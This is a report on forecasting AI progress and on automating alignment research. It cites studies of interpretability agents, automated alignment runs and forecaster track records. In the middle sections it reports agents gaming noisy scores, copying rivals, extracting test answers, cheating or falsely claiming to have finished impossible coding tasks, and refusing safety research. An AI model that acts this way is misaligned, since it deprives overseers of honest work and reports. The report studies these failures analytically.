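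Some tools also did well when tested separately but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Similarly, early gains in contact prediction did not immediately improve predictions of whole protein structures.

Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could test each new generation of agents on the same 56 models and plot the results over time, giving forecasters a series they now lack. But as the faults planted in these models become widely known, new agents may recognise them from their training data.

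### Labelling the inside of a network

Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a neural network do. AI can propose explanations quickly, but scoring them is hard.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent explain the parts of small language models that experts had already analysed in six published cases. The agent's explanations matched the experts' well enough to look competitive. But the experts' explanations were not always right. They had described one part as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most strongly to that word in only 42 percent of 150 examples. The model behind the agent also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Scoring an agent by its agreement with experts can therefore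 make it look better or worse than it is.

Automatic scores can be wrong too. A common method, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's activity into many features, which an AI model then labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to networks with random settings, which had learned nothing. In many cases, the automatic scores for these labels were about as high as those for trained networks. A forecaster who relied on these scores could have concluded that AI was close to explaining how models work.

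Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind's safety team got mainly negative results when it tried to use the same method, sparse autoencoders, for other tasks, so it moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team has had more success with agents that compare two versions of a model and describe how its behaviour changed. These agents have already helped several of its alignment projects.

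### Runs that were hard to judge

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, examines what agents do during long research runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings to a shared leaderboard.

In the first of three cases, the agents taught a model made-up concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Closer inspection showed that one agent had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to benefit from random variation in the score, and that another had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor.

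In another case, agents had to write an evidence-based blog post, which an AI model graded. They worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the researchers stepped in and asked for better research, the agents kept trying to raise their score.

The most successful run had a faulty score. The agents were trying to plant a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and they reached the top score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests and used them to find a better method. They did much the same when the team repeated the run. This suggests that agents can sometimes judge what is worth testing, at least when they have no score left to pursue. But their reports became so hard to understand that the team struggled to verify the work.

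### The case for rapid automation

Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiment, has long been optimistic about automating alignment research. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that judging work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Wen and colleagues' experience supports this, since they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them.

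In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He calls the rest conceptual research, and does not assume that it is easy to check. Agents could do much of the first kind, and some of that work would help with the second. For example, they could test and improve methods of evaluating research, such as ways for people to supervise AI work they could not judge unaided.

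The best evidence for this view is the August experiment, in which cheap agents beat experienced researchers and most of the gains held up on new tests and with larger models. The experiment also suggests that agents need little direction on such problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, agents did much better when each started with a different research direction.

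Automating scored work would also give researchers more time for unscored work. But the unscored work would then limit their output, so a large gain would require the agents' work to also make the remaining judgments easier.

### The case that judgment is the bottleneck

Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining judgments to stay difficult. Before releasing a new model, a company has to estimate how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Someone must decide how much each indirect test reveals about this and then combine the results.

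Combining the results of alignment studies is difficult because the studies may share a mistake. Suppose a company starts with even odds that a model is safe, and ten studies each double those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which still has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence. The probability that the model is unsafe is now about 5 percent, roughly 50 times as high. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share mistakes.

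They also expect reviewers to overlook more errors in AI's work than in people's. When developers train a model on human approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people do not notice. Some may be errors no person would make, such as an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the first clear sign might come after a company has released a dangerous model.

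The best evidence for this view is that scores have risen for the wrong reasons. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment extracted test answers, labels for random networks scored well, and a researcher at Arcadia Impact overlooked score-chasing in a run that seemed to have gone well. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent.

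However, researchers caught all of these errors, so these cases do not show how many errors go unnoticed. The argument also does not depend on agents deliberately sabotaging research, which researchers test for separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models, although two Claude models often refused to do the research.

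Researchers at the companies share some of these doubts. Shah and Farquhar write that automated auditing is very tractable but may not matter much for preventing the worst outcomes. Tests that could expose a model deliberately deceiving its examiners would be hugely important but seem very hard to build. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it does not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely with aligned models. Carlsmith, replying to a reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, agreed that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

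Chen and colleagues describe another reason alignment could fall behind. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to correct them would take much longer to score. In their experiment, five agents worked for 48 hours each, or 240 hours in total, and made about 150 attempts. If each attempt had taken a day, they would have had time for only ten.

The evidence favours the optimists' forecast for known faults with varied tests, where costs are already low enough for a collapse, but does not support extending it to the whole field. As in drug discovery, early steps have become much cheaper, but nobody has shown how well the tests predict the result that matters. A rising alignment score can also make a model look safer than it is, which is a different error from underestimating how close automation is because a measure of output is flat.

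### Signals to watch

Several measurements would help forecasters tell whether the unscored part of the field is changing.

| Signal | What it would reveal | Published in the studies above? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between independent expert reviewers | Whether people can judge AI's research consistently | No |
| Replication of AI-produced findings | Whether results hold for other teams, data and models | Partly: the original teams tested new data and larger models |
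| Review time per accepted result | The checking cost | No: Wen and colleagues give no hours |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How much the checks miss | For faults in models, but not for errors in research |
| Results on hidden tests | Whether agents have only learned the visible tests | Yes, for ten faults |
| Detected cheating | How often agents pursue the score instead of the goal | Yes: 2.4 percent for Chen and colleagues |
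| Refusal and sabotage | Whether agents will do safety research as asked | Yes, for four models |

The published signals mostly concern tasks that already have a score. Even the basic tests of judgment are missing. The UK AI Security Institute lists a validated test of how well AI gives research advice as an open problem, and it knows of no earlier work on one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of a research project that finished after their training data ends, then comparing how well agents and people continue it. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them.

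Forecasters should read some of these signals together. Experts may agree because they share the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement is stronger evidence if they also catch planted errors. If review time falls and reviewers still find as many planted errors, checking has become more efficient, and unscored research could soon become more efficient too.

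## How forecasters have handled these measures

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, but some predictions that AI would take over a whole job did not come true by their deadlines. Almost all the forecasts that have come due were about abilities, not costs, so they are weak evidence about how well people foresee a collapse in costs.

### Steinhardt's commissioned forecasts

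In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict progress on four tests. One was MATH, a set of contest problems with free-form answers, on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

Forecasters' central prediction for the best 2022 score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7 percent, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they predicted 57.1 percent and the best system scored about 68. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress on a third test, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, was somewhat slower than they had predicted.

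Google published the 50.3 percent result on the last day that counted for the forecasts. If it had waited a day, the official score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they had not expected scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, so they would still have underestimated the pace of progress.

The forecasting platform also limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which used a tool without that limit. The group estimated only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent, even by 2026.

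Better evidence was available, but it was limited. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release. When few people have tried a new test, a low score is weak evidence of how hard it will be to raise.

In July 2022 Steinhardt made a new forecast by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimating how much each would add. The score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of that forecast, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The list left out the extra text that developers would use to train larger models, but most of the other estimates were about right. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated progress this time, with a median forecast of 76.3 percent on the question *What will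 be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*.

The question's rules also barred calculators, which excluded the 84.3 percent that GPT-4 scored that August by running code. Someone who wanted to know when AI could solve such problems in practice would have cared more about this higher score.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

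| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because better language models contributed to all of them. Based on the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent, but could be as high as 2.3 percent if they tended to happen together.

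One of the errors was avoidable. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters saw only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had missed Google's 50.3 percent result, which came out around the time they were forecasting. They raised their forecasts in the final stage.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming no change or by extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A slow measure usually gives an accurate forecast on such questions.

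### The institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

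A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, each of the top four models had solved one, but together they had solved three. A forecaster who counted every problem that at least one model had solved would have started from 20 percent instead of 7 percent.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

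The median expert also expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Together, the two answers imply that the horizon would double in about seven months during 2026, then take roughly three years to double again. Medians from separate questions may not match any one person's view, but the experts as a group seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour horizon, and the public gave 2037.

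The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes a cost limit, which is rare in such surveys. The AI must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI at that limit would still be far from the break-even point. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050.

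Forecasts have been more accurate when people extended recent trends. For 2025, median forecasts were about right on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that some respondents did not extend the Cybench trend and simply expected the test to be hard.

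Specialists still underestimated AI progress in early 2026. Cotra made software forecasts for the year on 14 January and found them much too conservative a month later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also reports that two generations of models in a row exceeded its author's expectations. Its forecast treats software tasks that are easy to check as a separate category.

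### Forecasts of automation that came due unmet

In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts were that AI would provide telephone banking as well as a human by 2022 and translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the survey's milestones and marked both as not yet achieved, but described the grading as hard and subjective. Whether AI has met the translation milestone, for example, depends on which languages and texts count. Hinton's prediction about radiologists, described earlier, also failed as a forecast about a whole job.

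Some recent forecasts were also too fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years ahead would take just over three years.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

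The goal was loosely worded. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly. The Decoder also reported that by March 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing a system that could take on tasks lasting a few days.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal of building an AI research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later that month a research lead at the company said its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help (Constantin, *We now have an AI research intern*, 2026).

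By that definition, OpenAI seems to have met its goal on time. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced.

It is less clear that the intern met the original aim of speeding up research significantly. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use.

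OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output.

### Interviews and timeline models

Two years earlier, Owen (2024) had interviewed eight AI researchers about the next five years for *Automation of AI R&D*. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only modest effects. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

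OpenAI's account of its agents already resembles what the two optimists described. All eight predicted that automation would centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results, and that has been fairly accurate so far. Four were concerned about the effort of checking unreliable work, and three thought a shortage of computing power might hold automation back.

Newer forecasts often come from explicit models. The AI Futures Project's model estimates when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its two main forecasters, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. The other, Eli Lifland, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

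Faster progress explains only part of Kokotajlo's change. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, but he also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought was necessary, from three years of work to one.

The next table uses a simplified version of the model to show how much such choices matter. It assumes a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours a year, and starts from either a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) or an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours (Mythos preview, May 2026).

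| Measure and threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, one year of work | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| 50% horizon, three years of work | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| 80% horizon, one year of work | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| 80% horizon, three years of work | December 2029 | May 2031 |

The dates span almost three years, and they would vary more if the doubling time changed. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take

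d × (1 − g^n)/(1 − g) months.

Going from 3.1 hours to one year of work takes about 9.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, they take 25 months in total and end in June 2028. If each is 10 percent longer, they take 57 months and end in early 2031. Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that a similar setting in the full model can move its date from 2028 to 2049.

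Kwa therefore built a model that leaves out time horizons and has 8 settings instead of 33. It estimates the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that researchers' output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Its median date for 99 percent automation is 2032.

The forecast date also depends on the threshold. In Kwa's model, going from 90 to 99 percent automation takes slightly more doublings of effective compute than going from 50 to 90 percent. Someone who thinks a tenfold increase in researchers' output is enough could therefore expect a much earlier date than someone who requires a hundredfold increase.

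The AI Futures Project later revised its own model to use evidence on uplift and revenue, and its dates became only slightly earlier. The small change is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the settings both times. Neither model has a track record. Kwa considered testing his model on data from before 2026 but thought it probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

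### Three causes of error

The clearest errors in these records came from trusting a lagging metric. The superforecasters who missed Google's result relied on an old MATH score, and some Cybench forecasters ignored a rising trend. Roach and Ideker's bet on the genome and AlQuraishi's forecast for protein structures were also too cautious, although they knew their fields well.

A forecaster who correctly predicts AI's abilities can still misjudge the break-even point, and so be wrong about when people will use it. This happened in radiology, where doctors still had to check each scan. Kokotajlo's revision shows that even specialists can change a similar threshold by a factor of three within a few months.

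Forecasters who ignore bottlenecks may misjudge a whole job even when they are right about one task. They would make this mistake if they took 3.1 agent-workdays to mean that OpenAI's research was going three times as fast, because people still set priorities and experiments still need chips.

The resolved questions rarely let us tell these last two errors apart. Telephone banking might have missed its date because AI was not good enough, because its mistakes cost too much to catch, or because banks were slow to change their systems. Finding out would require a survey that covers the success rate, the cost of an accepted result and the output of the whole job. If success rose as predicted but cost did not fall, the forecaster misjudged the break-even point. If cost fell but total output hardly changed, the forecaster overlooked a bottleneck.

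The records also don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views on those risks.

### A worked forecast for one research task

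Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict the cost of running a small training experiment that a researcher has already specified. A skilled person needs eight hours to write the code, run the experiment and report the result.

The output measure is the average cost of an accepted result, counting staff time and agent fees. The number of experiments would be a worse choice, because it also rises when a company buys more chips. The component measure is the share of day-long tasks that agents finish without help, which is roughly 35 percent according to OpenAI. OpenAI's tasks may differ from the ones measured here, so that figure is only a starting point.

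At $150 an hour, the researcher costs $1,200. We can assume an agent's attempt costs $100, a little less than an eight-hour run on RE-Bench in 2024. Both methods use the same chips for the experiment, so we can leave out their cost. The cost of checking is the hardest to estimate because a mistake can be in the experiment's setup, as GPT-6 Astra's was in Epoch AI's test.

| Time to check | Break-even point | Cost of trying the agent first, at 35% success |
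|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15% | $955 |
| 2 hours | 33% | $1,180 |
| 4 hours | 58% | $1,480 |

With a two-hour check, the agent has only just passed the break-even point, so the average cost has barely moved. The forecaster can now define three outcomes for the end of 2028:

- **Cost collapse:** the average cost is below $400. With a two-hour check, even an agent that never failed would cost $400, so checking or attempts must also become cheaper.
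- **False alarm:** agents finish more than 80 percent of these tasks without help, but the cost is still $400 or more.
- **Trend continuation:** agents finish 80 percent or less, and the cost falls slowly or not at all.

If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, raising the success rate on eight-hour tasks from one-third to 80 percent takes 3.7 doublings of the time horizon. This would take 15 months if horizons double every four months and 26 months if they double every seven, so at either rate success passes 80 percent before the end of 2028. However, real research is messier than METR's tasks and progress could slow, so a 70 percent chance of passing 80 percent by then seems reasonable.

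Cheaper checking is less certain. The average cost would fall below $400 only if a check took less than 72 minutes at 90 percent success, or less than 24 minutes at 80 percent. If agents pass 80 percent, the forecaster might give checking a 40 percent chance of becoming cheap enough. The probability of a collapse is then 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent, which leaves 42 percent for a false alarm and 30 percent for trend continuation.

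These are judgments, and base rates are a reason for caution. Raising the probability of a collapse from the 10 percent used in the earlier example to 28 percent requires evidence 3.5 times as likely before a collapse as in other cases. Easily checked code and rapidly improving agents might justify that increase, but a forecaster who doubts that they do should choose a lower number.

By mid-2027, the success rate on these tasks should be about 64 percent if horizons double every four months, or 51 percent if they double every seven. The next table shows how that rate and three other observations could change the forecast. Each row changes only one of the two probabilities above.

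| Observation by mid-2027 | Cost collapse | False alarm | Trend continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Agents finish more than 65% without help | 36% | 54% | 10% |
| Agents finish less than 45% without help | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Checks take under 45 minutes and catch as many planted errors as before | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Staff find more serious errors after accepting results | 14% | 56% | 30% |

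A higher success rate raises the chance of a false alarm more than it raises the chance of a collapse, because agents can finish more experiments without making each one quicker to check.
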